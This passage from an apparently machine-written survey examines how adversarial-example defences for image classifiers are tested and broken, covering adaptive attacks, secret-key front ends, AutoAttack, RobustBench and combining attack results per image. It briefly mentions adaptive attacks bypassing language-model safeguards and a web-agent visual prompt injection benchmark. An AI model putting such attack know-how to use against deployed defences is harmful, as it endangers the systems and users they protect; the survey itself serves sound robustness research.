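Three of these defences include adversarial training, and all three were less robust than adversarial training alone. For example, without the pixel reconstruction, the network behind it would have kept over 40% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak for the combined system, so the network never learned to resist the worst perturbations. They sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences, and twelve groups confirmed them.

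### Re-tests since 2024

Defences still fail once the attacker knows them, though the first test is now more often a standard attack suite than an attack that leaves out the defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the defence had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

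AutoAttack ran on the complete defended model but was not designed for it. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule for combining predictions was masking the gradients. They computed perturbations on a copy of the model that simply averaged the predictions, then applied them to the real model. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.6%, and averaging over the noise, taking more steps and changing the loss reduced it further to about 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to about 14%. They used only 100 images from each dataset, which is enough to establish falls this large.

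The first version of the re-test by Zhang and colleagues exaggerated the damage. It ran the attack in stages and measured the budget from the end of the previous stage instead of from the clean image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's inventors found the mistake. In the corrected 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. Re-tests need checking too, because a tester who expects a defence to fail may not question a result of 0% accuracy.

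In 2026 the same problem appeared in a defence built on adversarial training. It gives each class a dummy partner, so a network for ten classes computes twenty scores. The network learns to assign clean images of cats to "cat" and attacked ones to "dummy cat", and a final rule turns "dummy cat" back into "cat". AutoAttack tries to raise any other score above that of the true class, and the dummy is the easiest one to raise. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, used their knowledge of the final rule to push down the scores of the true class and its dummy together:

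| Training method with dummy classes | Dataset | AutoAttack | Attack that accounts for the dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART, a variant | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training, a variant | CIFAR-10 | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| Standard adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 25.20% | 10.55% |

Elsewhere Yu and colleagues report 56.80% and 26.42% for what seems to be the defence in the first row, but the fall is about 30 points in both sets of figures. The only hidden part of this defence was a rule for reading the output, yet an attack designed without knowledge of that rule missed half of the errors that could be found.

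Defences meant to protect the privacy of training images have also failed against attacks adapted to them. *Model inversion* attacks reconstruct these images from a trained classifier, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptations recovered substantially more than the fixed attacks used to evaluate the defences. In language models, adaptive attacks have bypassed twelve safeguards, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that such attacks expose weaknesses in defences that look robust against fixed ones.

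### Why adversarial training has no gap

A classifier defended only by adversarial training has no separate component to hide, so semi-white-box and white-box attackers can run the same attacks. The difference between their results is zero by definition.

A zero gap between accuracy under the two attacks does not show that a classifier is robust, because an undefended network has one too. The ordinary network on RobustBench has 0.0% accuracy under both. The evidence for adversarial training is that accuracy stays well above zero even when the attacks improve. Zhang and colleagues call it the exception among empirical defences and say that all the others "end up broken". The only other approaches they count as successful come with guarantees, either certificates or randomised smoothing, which averages the predictions for many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high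 probability.

The measured accuracy of an adversarially trained network can still fall in a re-test if the search for adversarial examples improves. In the networks of Tjeng and colleagues, the exact worst-case error was between 0.3 and 9.8 points higher than PGD had found. Training on a weak attack is a worse problem, as the networks trained on FGSM showed. But neither problem comes from hiding the defence, and a tester can look for both using the weights alone.

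The gap between semi-white-box and white-box results can return when the defender adds another component. The blending in Mixup Inference and the rule for dummy classes are both added to adversarially trained weights, and in both cases attackers who ignored the addition overestimated the robustness of the full defence.

A certificate that covers the front end and the classifier together also limits the gap, because accuracy cannot fall below the certified accuracy under either attack. The theorem of Bafna and colleagues gives no such minimum, because it bounds the error in the recovered image without proving that the decision stays the same.

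The sparsifying front end's accuracies on the 3s and 7s under the semi-white-box and white-box attacks were also less than three points apart, although the white-box attack caused twice as many errors. Marzi and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the worse result, but they invented the defence and ran both tests themselves.

### Which defences get re-tested

A tester who wants to publish a broken defence has reason to choose one that looks breakable. If most re-tests began that way, readers could infer little from them about defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues did expect the sparse Fourier transform to fail easily, and they thought the pixel-reconstruction defence too similar to others that had already failed.

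How the testers chose their cases answers part of this objection. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Athalye and Carlini took both white-box defences from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and they reported the result for every defence they selected. They had expected the defence with a detector for each class to survive.

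The thirteen defences were not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues skipped defences that they expected to fail for the same reason as one already chosen. In a random sample, thirteen failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defences fail. The failures also varied in degree, from 0% accuracy to the 43.9% that remained for Mixup Inference.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched ten years of papers for defences against adversarial examples and found 1,652 candidates. Of these, 211 were clearly defences, differed from one another and had public code. The others include false matches and dozens of variants of adversarial training, which they regard as the same defence for testing. They could get only 46 of the 211 to run. By comparison, re-testers had shown just over thirty published defences to be ineffective.

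This count leaves out most of the defences that probably held up. A tester who breaks one variant of adversarial training would probably break the others, so there is little reason to include more than a few. Failed attacks are also hard to publish. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. An unsuccessful attack presumably counts for even less.

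How researchers choose which defences to attack affects what the published results imply about untested defences. It does not change the results for defences they tested, such as the sparse Fourier transform, which gives no measurable protection against the attack that Tramèr and colleagues ran.

Automated testing could reduce the problem, because a program can attack every defence whose code runs. In the 2025 benchmark, the best language-model agent had a success rate of only 21% on real defences. This low rate reflects the limits of agents at the time, since the benchmark included defences that human researchers had already broken.

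## Whether a defence may rely on being unknown

Many defences fail once attackers know about them, but attackers can't tailor an attack to a defence they don't know exists. If a company could keep its front end secret, the semi-white-box result would apply to the attackers it faces. Researchers disagree about whether a defender may rely on such secrecy.

### The case for assuming that the attacker knows

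In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. Anyone who builds or uses a cipher machine can leak its design, and replacing the design is slow and expensive. A key is short, few people need it, and its owner can change it quickly.

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model. They also see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since any defence should at least withstand one. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker when they re-tested detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They now ask researchers not to cite that work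 to justify such tests.

Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This is true of worst-case error, which no attacker can exceed, whatever they know. A harmful perturbation may still exist even if a poorly informed attacker fails to find it.

An attacker can also identify a hidden front end from the system's answers. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies attackers who see only the classifier's decisions. Adding one preprocessing step made the best such attacks up to seven times less effective, because most of these steps ignore some differences between images and the attacker wastes queries on them. But those ignored differences also help the attacker identify the step. For example, a front end that rounds pixels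 to multiples of 0.25 treats 0.50 and 0.51 alike, and an attacker can look for such pairs. Sitawarin and colleagues needed only a few hundred queries to work out the preprocessing step, and attacks that took it into account were as effective as attacks on the model alone.

An attacker may not need to identify the front end. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested an attacker who sends training images to the defended system, records its decisions and trains a new network on them. The attacker then computes perturbations on that network. Since the decisions come from the front end and the classifier together, the new network can pick up some of the front end's effect even if the attacker doesn't know that the front end exists.

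### The attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector

In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) defend the semi-white-box test. They argue that when a defence isn't public, an attacker could get full knowledge of it only from an insider. Organisations have other protections against insiders, such as restricting access and monitoring staff, so a detector shouldn't have to stop them alone.

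Miller and colleagues think an attacker can learn about the classifier much more easily than about the detector. An attacker can often guess which type of classifier works best for a task and train a similar one, or copy the real one by querying it. The detector may offer nothing to query if the system doesn't announce when it has rejected an image. The researchers therefore think it is both realistic and fairer to the defender to assume that the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector.

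ADA is a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the network. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who didn't know about ADA could fool the classifier and escape detection with at most about 13% of images. An attack designed with full knowledge of ADA raised this to about 25%. Secrecy therefore roughly halved the attacker's success, but that benefit would disappear as soon as an attacker learned how the detector worked. A better attack might also succeed on more than 25% of images.

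The argument is also weaker for a front end than for a silent detector. A detector that never reports its findings gives the attacker little to learn from, whereas a front end can affect every decision. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed for the dropout detector that attacks on a substitute work well against the real one, although Miller and colleagues later wrote that nobody had shown this for any detector. Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew the type of detector, so their result doesn't cover a completely unknown defence.

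Miller and colleagues also object that near-perfect detection under a white-box attack may be impossible. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but the white-box figure still matters, because a defence that stops 75% of fully informed attacks may be worth using.

### Attackers who never compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data on some 9,000 pages that its phishing-website detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

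Others have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. One recurring problem it lists is that academics had staged attacks when it was unclear who would want to carry them out in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that attackers of network intrusion detectors have neither the model's gradients nor a system built to answer their queries.

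None of this favours the semi-white-box result over the white-box one, because both attackers compute gradients. If real attackers use only old phishing tricks, the defender should test those tricks, and both figures overstate present threats. Apruzzese and colleagues make a better argument for the semi-white-box test, which is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. A defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is therefore still valuable if most attackers are poorly informed.

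However, the easiest method of attack can change. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, agree that adversarial examples are rarely the easiest method, but describe a case in Gmail where such examples were the better choice. The lack of recorded incidents is also limited evidence, because people can report only the attacks they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides on whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

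Worst-case error also matters when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one quickly.

### Does a white-box result settle black-box robustness?

Mahmood and colleagues write that "White-box robustness does not automatically mean black-box robustness." They mean robustness as measured by an attack, which is a different quantity from the one Carlini and colleagues discuss, so the two positions don't conflict. If a defence masks its gradients, a white-box attack may fail where a black-box attack that doesn't use those gradients succeeds. Seven of the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested improved security against black-box attacks by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

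Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list signs that a white-box attack has searched poorly, and one is that a black-box attack beats it. The remedy is to include black-box attacks in the white-box test and keep the worst result for each image. An untried attack may still cause a higher error than the one measured, so Mahmood and colleagues are right that a single white-box figure is not conclusive.

White-box results seem to predict black-box robustness when they come from strong attacks on models without masked gradients. *RobustBlack* reports that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks on ImageNet fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained network from 2020. However, success rose by an average of 6.49 percentage points when attackers computed perturbations on robust surrogate networks instead of ordinary ones.

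### A secret key instead of a secret design

A defender can accept Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep something secret. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, publish the whole algorithm of their front end and hide only a key. The front end divides an image into small blocks and changes every block in the same way, as the key dictates. They tested three versions:

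- **Pixel shuffling** rearranges the numbers within each block.
- **Bit flipping** inverts half of them, so that on a scale from 0 to 1 a value x becomes 1 − x.
- **FFX encryption** replaces half of them with encrypted values.

The defender trains the classifier on images transformed with the key, so it works well only on images transformed the same way. AprilPyone and Kiya give the attacker the weights and the algorithm but not the key. This attacker falls between the semi-white-box and white-box attackers of Marzi and colleagues.

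With 4 × 4 blocks and FFX encryption, the classifier had 92.30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% under PGD at ε = 8/255 when the attacker used a wrong key. An adversarially trained network had 46.44% accuracy under PGD. The comparison is uneven because an adversarially trained network keeps nothing secret from the attacker.

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried to find the key. A 4 × 4 block in three colours contains 48 numbers, which allows about 10⁶¹ keys for shuffling and 3 × 10¹³ for flipping. Random guessing therefore rarely helps. But an attacker with the weights can search more cleverly:

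1. Start with a random key and measure the model's accuracy on 128 images.
2. Swap two entries of the pattern that the key produces.
3. Keep the swap if accuracy improves.
4. Repeat for every pair of entries, ten times over.

This takes at most 11,280 trial swaps. The table shows the attack success rates for 4 × 4 blocks:

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | PGD with a wrong key | PGD after random guessing | PGD after the search |
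|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% | 4.45% | 3.70% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 4.64% | 3.82% | 77.76% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% | 1.23% | 3.27% |

The search defeated bit flipping, probably because a partly correct key produces partly correct images, so the attacker can tell from the accuracy when a swap has helped. In a good cipher, a key with one wrong digit is as useless as any other wrong key. AprilPyone and Kiya say that an attacker can't extract the key from the model, but their own result for bit flipping contradicts this. The other two versions resisted this search, though a better search might succeed.

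The key doesn't make the network more robust. Shuffling moves pixel values and flipping inverts them, so a perturbation within the budget stays within it. An attacker with the key can run PGD on the network behind the transformation and then convert the perturbation back. That network had no adversarial training, so its worst-case error is probably close to that of an undefended one, on which PGD succeeded every time. The high accuracies therefore measure how well the key stays hidden.

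### When a wrong key is good enough

In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) looked for a more efficient way to train many ImageNet classifiers protected by pixel shuffling. They fine-tuned a copy of a public model for each key, so that every device could have its own copy. They either retrained the whole model or used LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights, here about 1.6% of the total.

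They tested two attackers with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. One computed perturbations on the public model and ignored the key. The other fine-tuned a copy of the public model with a guessed key and attacked that. The accuracies were:

| Fine-tuning | Block size | Clean images | Attack that ignored the key | Attack with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
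| Whole model | 8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| Whole model | 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The attack that ignored the key left all six models with nearly the same accuracy, between 78.44% and 78.96%. A tester who ran only that attack would have missed that an attack using a guessed key almost completely broke one of them, even though the guess was wrong. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully capture the transformation, which would leave models with different keys similar enough for attacks to transfer between them.

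### What a defender must show

Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. In their example, a fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Noise drawn anew for each input can meet both conditions, as long as the defence still works when the attacker knows the noise distribution.

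A secret design is usually hard to replace and to keep secret. Replacing a front end may mean designing a new one and retraining the classifier, and Sitawarin and colleagues show that an attacker can identify one with few queries. A key is easier to replace, but in the ImageNet experiments a new key still required 15 hours of full fine-tuning on four graphics processors, or 20 hours on one with LoRA, the version that failed.

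If the attacker may have the weights, the defender must also show that the weights don't reveal the key, which bit flipping failed to do. The defender should give the attacker everything except the key, state how many queries the attacker may make, and include attacks with estimated keys and with models trained on other keys. The defender should then repeat the test with the correct key to show how much protection remains if the key leaks.

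### Three deployments

When a company puts a classifier on users' phones, it hands over the weights, the front end and any key. Special hardware may make them hard to read, but *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) notes that decision-based attacks also work on models protected this way, such as a phone's authentication system. A phone's owner can query an offline model for as long as they like, without the logging and blocking that an online service can use. The company should therefore judge the defence by its white-box result. A separate key for each phone could stop an attack from working on other phones, if models with different keys really differ, but it doesn't protect a phone whose owner is the attacker.

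A private service built on a public model has more reason to rely on being unknown, but only if the parts it adds are secret and affect its decisions. Gmail used Magika, a public model that identifies file types, to send attachments to the right malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the public version unchanged, and confirmed this by sending it test files. They could then compute attacks on their own copy. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and such files could get past the whole malware detection system.

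Google then deployed a defence that relies on a small set of secrets. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that query and transfer attacks remain possible. A service that hides which public model it uses may not keep that secret for long, since *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) presents an attack to identify the public encoder behind a private service. The defender should assume that attackers know the base model, and should test how many queries attackers need to learn the rest.

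Once a defence is published, its design is no longer secret. Someone who deployed the sparsifying front end of Marzi and colleagues could still hide the wavelet and the sparsity level, but this would give little protection. Ten wavelets and twenty sparsity levels give only 200 combinations, and an attacker could compute a perturbation for each. For the 3s and 7s, the accuracy to rely on is therefore at most the 94.62% measured under the white-box attack, rather than the 97.31% measured under the semi-white-box attack.

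## Reading the two results together

A tester who has run both attacks has two accuracies for the same defended classifier. Each may stay high or fall, and the four combinations support different conclusions:

| Accuracy under the semi-white-box attack | Accuracy under the white-box attack | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The defence may be robust, or both attacks may have failed |
| High | Low | The defence depended on being unknown |
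| Low | High | The white-box attack failed |
| Low | Low | The defence gives little protection |

"High" and "low" accuracy are relative to the same classifier without the defence, attacked with the same budget. An accuracy of 40% is a large gain if the undefended classifier has 0%, but a loss if the network behind the defence is adversarially trained and reaches 44% on its own.

The results are hardest to interpret when accuracy is high under both attacks, because error under attack is only a lower bound on worst-case error.

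White-box attacks can also do less damage than less informed ones on large modern networks. RobustBench lists a defence that adds a block based on a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. AutoAttack, run on the whole system, left 71.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When testers added perturbations computed on the original network, without the block, accuracy fell to 64.20%. The original network's accuracy is 66.56% by itself, so the block made it slightly worse.

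### The 3s and 7s at ρ = 2%

The support vector machine of Marzi and colleagues had more than 94% accuracy under both attacks with the sparsifying front end and 0% without it. Either the front end works or both attacks failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

The attacks do not seem to have failed badly, since the same kind of formula completely defeated the undefended classifier and the better-informed attack did more damage, as expected. Doubt remains about images whose support an attacker could change, and the small-step attack could test those. A little of the front end's success also comes from the attacker not knowing about it, since the white-box attack caused twice as many errors as the semi-white-box attack.

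### Combining results image by image

Suppose that one attack fools a classifier on 10 of 100 images and another fools it on 12, with 6 images in common. The first attack alone accounts for 4 images, the second alone for 6, and both for 6, which makes 16. The error is therefore at least 16%, although neither attack exceeds 12%. The attacker may use a different perturbation for each image, so an image counts as an error if any attack succeeds on it. In symbols, for n images and a set of attacks a,

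(1/n) Σₓ maxₐ 1(a fools x) ≥ maxₐ (1/n) Σₓ 1(a fools x).

The left side is the combined error, and the right side is the error under the best single attack. The average error over attacks is a worse measure than either, because adding a weak attack lowers it and makes the classifier look more robust. In the example, the average is 11%. Croce and colleagues list averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

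The two totals alone don't determine the combined error, which could be anything from 12% to 22% here, so a tester needs to save the result for each image to calculate it. For the 3s and 7s, the published totals imply a combined error between 5.38% and 6.66%, if the images that the classifier misclassified before the attack are still misclassified under both attacks.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, measured how much two attacks overlap on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. PGD and an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method both succeeded on 54.71% of the images. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84%, and the other attack alone on 1.57%. The combined error is 58.12%, compared with 56.55% for PGD. Carlini and colleagues note that the error from the strongest single attack is often very close to the combined error, but they still recommend the combined one. The combined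 error also settles comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another.

This practice is now common. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the worst result for each image across FGSM, PGD at two lengths, a Carlini–Wagner attack and the clean image, so that an attack that accidentally corrects a misclassified image doesn't raise the accuracy.

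### Choosing a defence's parameter

A defender who wants the best sparsity level has to repeat the whole comparison at each candidate value:

1. Retrain the classifier for that value, if the defence calls for retraining.
2. Tune every attack again, including its step size, number of steps, restarts and gradient substitute.
3. Run all the attacks and combine their results image by image.
4. Plot the combined error against the parameter and choose the value where it is lowest.
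5. Measure the final error on images that played no part in the choice.

The sweep should include a value that switches the defence off, such as ρ = 100%, where the attacks ought to succeed as they do on the undefended classifier.

Retuning matters because the best attack settings depend on the defence. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 networks with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. A step of ε/4 was most often the best, but 2ε was best mainly on networks that masked their gradients. If a front end masks gradients more at one parameter value than at another, a fixed step size will make the front end at the first value look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking the number of steps by doubling it and seeing whether the attack finds more errors.

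Suppose that a tester tries four sparsity levels on 1,000 images and counts these errors:

| ρ | Semi-white-box attack | White-box attack | Both | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 75 | 38 | 79 |
| 2% | 48 | 62 | 40 | 70 |
| 5% | 90 | 58 | 50 | 98 |
| 10% | 210 | 120 | 100 | 230 |

A tester who used only the white-box attack would choose ρ = 5% and expect an error of 5.8%, although the two attacks together already cause 9.8%. With only the semi-white-box attack, the tester would choose 1%. Combining the two results leads to 2%, though the difference between 70 and 79 errors could be chance. As the four-pixel image showed, the combined results can still lead to the wrong choice if both attacks search poorly at one setting, so the small-step attack belongs in the sweep too.

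Deciding whether to use a defence at all is a sweep with two values, on and off, and here there are real cases. MeanSparse, the operator that sparsifies a trained network's internal features, has three entries on RobustBench's CIFAR lists for which the accuracy of the underlying network is also known:

| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, after adding BPDA |
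|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

A defender who ran only AutoAttack would switch MeanSparse on in all three cases, but the attack that approximates MeanSparse's gradient shows that leaving it off is better each time.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

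AutoAttack is the standard form of per-image combination. Its four attacks search in different ways:

- **APGD with the usual loss** is a version of PGD that starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the most damaging point so far.
- **Targeted APGD** aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides the true class's lead by the gap between other scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. With the usual loss, such scaling can round the gradient to zero.
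- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran this suite with the same settings on 49 networks without random components. It left lower accuracy than the original papers had reported on all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points on 13. The accuracies for four of the CIFAR-10 networks, at a budget of about 8/255, show why one attack isn't enough:

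| Network | APGD, usual loss | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Layers that pass on only their largest outputs | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| A 2020 defence with 93.52% clean accuracy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

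On the network in the third row, FAB found no errors beyond those on clean images, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did the most damage of any single attack. Even the 18.50% robust accuracy measured with all the attacks combined was too high. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, which testers reached with 30 restarts of Square Attack.

RobustBench lists each entry's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. The top CIFAR-10 network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July and counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget, none published after 2024.

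Croce and colleagues' leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack is reliable on them. The sparsifying front end would not be excluded on any of these grounds. But AutoAttack would follow the front end's plain projected gradient, and in most of the MNIST comparisons, attacks using that gradient did less damage than attacks that ignored the front end.

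Croce and Hein offer a version for random defences, which averages 20 gradients per step. It omits FAB because that attack's perturbations stop so close to the decision boundary that another random draw can undo them. For each image, it keeps the attack that does best on average over five runs, to avoid counting chance errors. In seven of nine tests, accuracy was more than ten points below the published figure. Croce and colleagues still exclude such defences because averaging gradients is sometimes not enough.

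Defences that adapt to their input need attacks designed for them. The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares each image with class averages that depend partly on the network's predictions for the current batch. A tiny change to an image can flip a prediction and shift the averages abruptly, which disrupts gradient attacks. Wang therefore computes perturbations on two substitutes, the classifier without the new component and a smoothed copy of the defence, and also runs Square Attack on the real system. The best network's accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, but Wang measured both figures with the paper's own attack settings, so the 76.4% isn't directly comparable with RobustBench's 73.71%. Wang reports the minimum accuracy across the attacks. If that means the lowest accuracy under any single attack, counting an image as correct only when the network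 classifies it correctly under every attack could lower the figure further.

### Stronger attacks in 2026

Even on ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack misses some errors. Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to PGD's loss, which rewards lowering the probability of the true class, although an attack succeeds only if another class overtakes it. On one image, PGD reduced the true class to 30.25%, but the runner-up reached only 20.24%, so the classifier was still correct. Another attack left the true class at 34.74% but succeeded because it raised one wrong class to 57.45%.

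The SDM attack first lowers the true class's probability. It then pushes down the probabilities of lower-ranked classes one rank at a time, so that more of the total goes to the strongest wrong class. On four adversarially trained ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10, SDM's average success rate was 54.30%, compared with 50.07% for APGD with the usual loss.

The comparison with the full AutoAttack is much closer. Across eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, SDM alone had a success rate 0.25 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, with 15–20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by an average of 0.41 points. For defences of this type, AutoAttack's remaining error therefore seems small next to the drops of several points for MeanSparse and the differential-equation defence.

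### Robustness curves

RobustBench compares networks at one budget, and a different budget can change their order. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 classifiers, most of them defended, with 15 attacks and plotted accuracy against the budget and against the number of attack steps or queries. They compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Ordinary adversarial training was more accurate on clean images (87.3% to 84.9%), TRADES was more accurate under white-box attack at ε = 0.05, and ordinary adversarial training was more accurate again at ε = 0.15.

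The order also depended on the type of attack. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the iterative attack is PGD without a random start:

| Defence | White-box, iterative | Transfer, iterative | Queries, NES attack | Queries, NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Averaging over random noise | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
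| Ensemble with diverse outputs | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

The noise defence ranks first under one query attack and third under the white-box attack. Dong and colleagues think its random predictions mislead attacks that estimate gradients from queries.

When the order changes with the type of attack, combining the attacks resolves much of the disagreement, because the noise defence is at most 23.5% accurate against an attacker who can use any of them. When the order changes with the budget, the change may be real, since worst-case error depends on ε and two curves can cross even under perfect attacks. But the crossing between TRADES and adversarial training comes from separate attacks, not a combined curve, so a stronger search might move it. Croce and colleagues also point out that some accuracies in this benchmark are higher than those in the original papers.

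Later results also show that the ranking of defenses can depend on the type of attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network had 71.40% accuracy under APGD with the usual loss and another had 61.74%, but under the full AutoAttack the first had 36.45% and the second 59.53%. RobustBench can't confirm or refute the finding about budgets, because each of its lists for adversarial perturbations uses a single budget. Liu and colleagues did vary the budget, but they used one training method, and the ranking that changed was between attacks. On CIFAR-10, SDM beat APGD at budgets up to 12/255 and narrowly lost to it from 16/255, although they write that SDM was strongest at every budget.

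Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget for every defence. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve in one run, because the tester can count the images whose perturbation fits within each budget. With PGD, the tester can find the smallest successful budget for each image by binary search.
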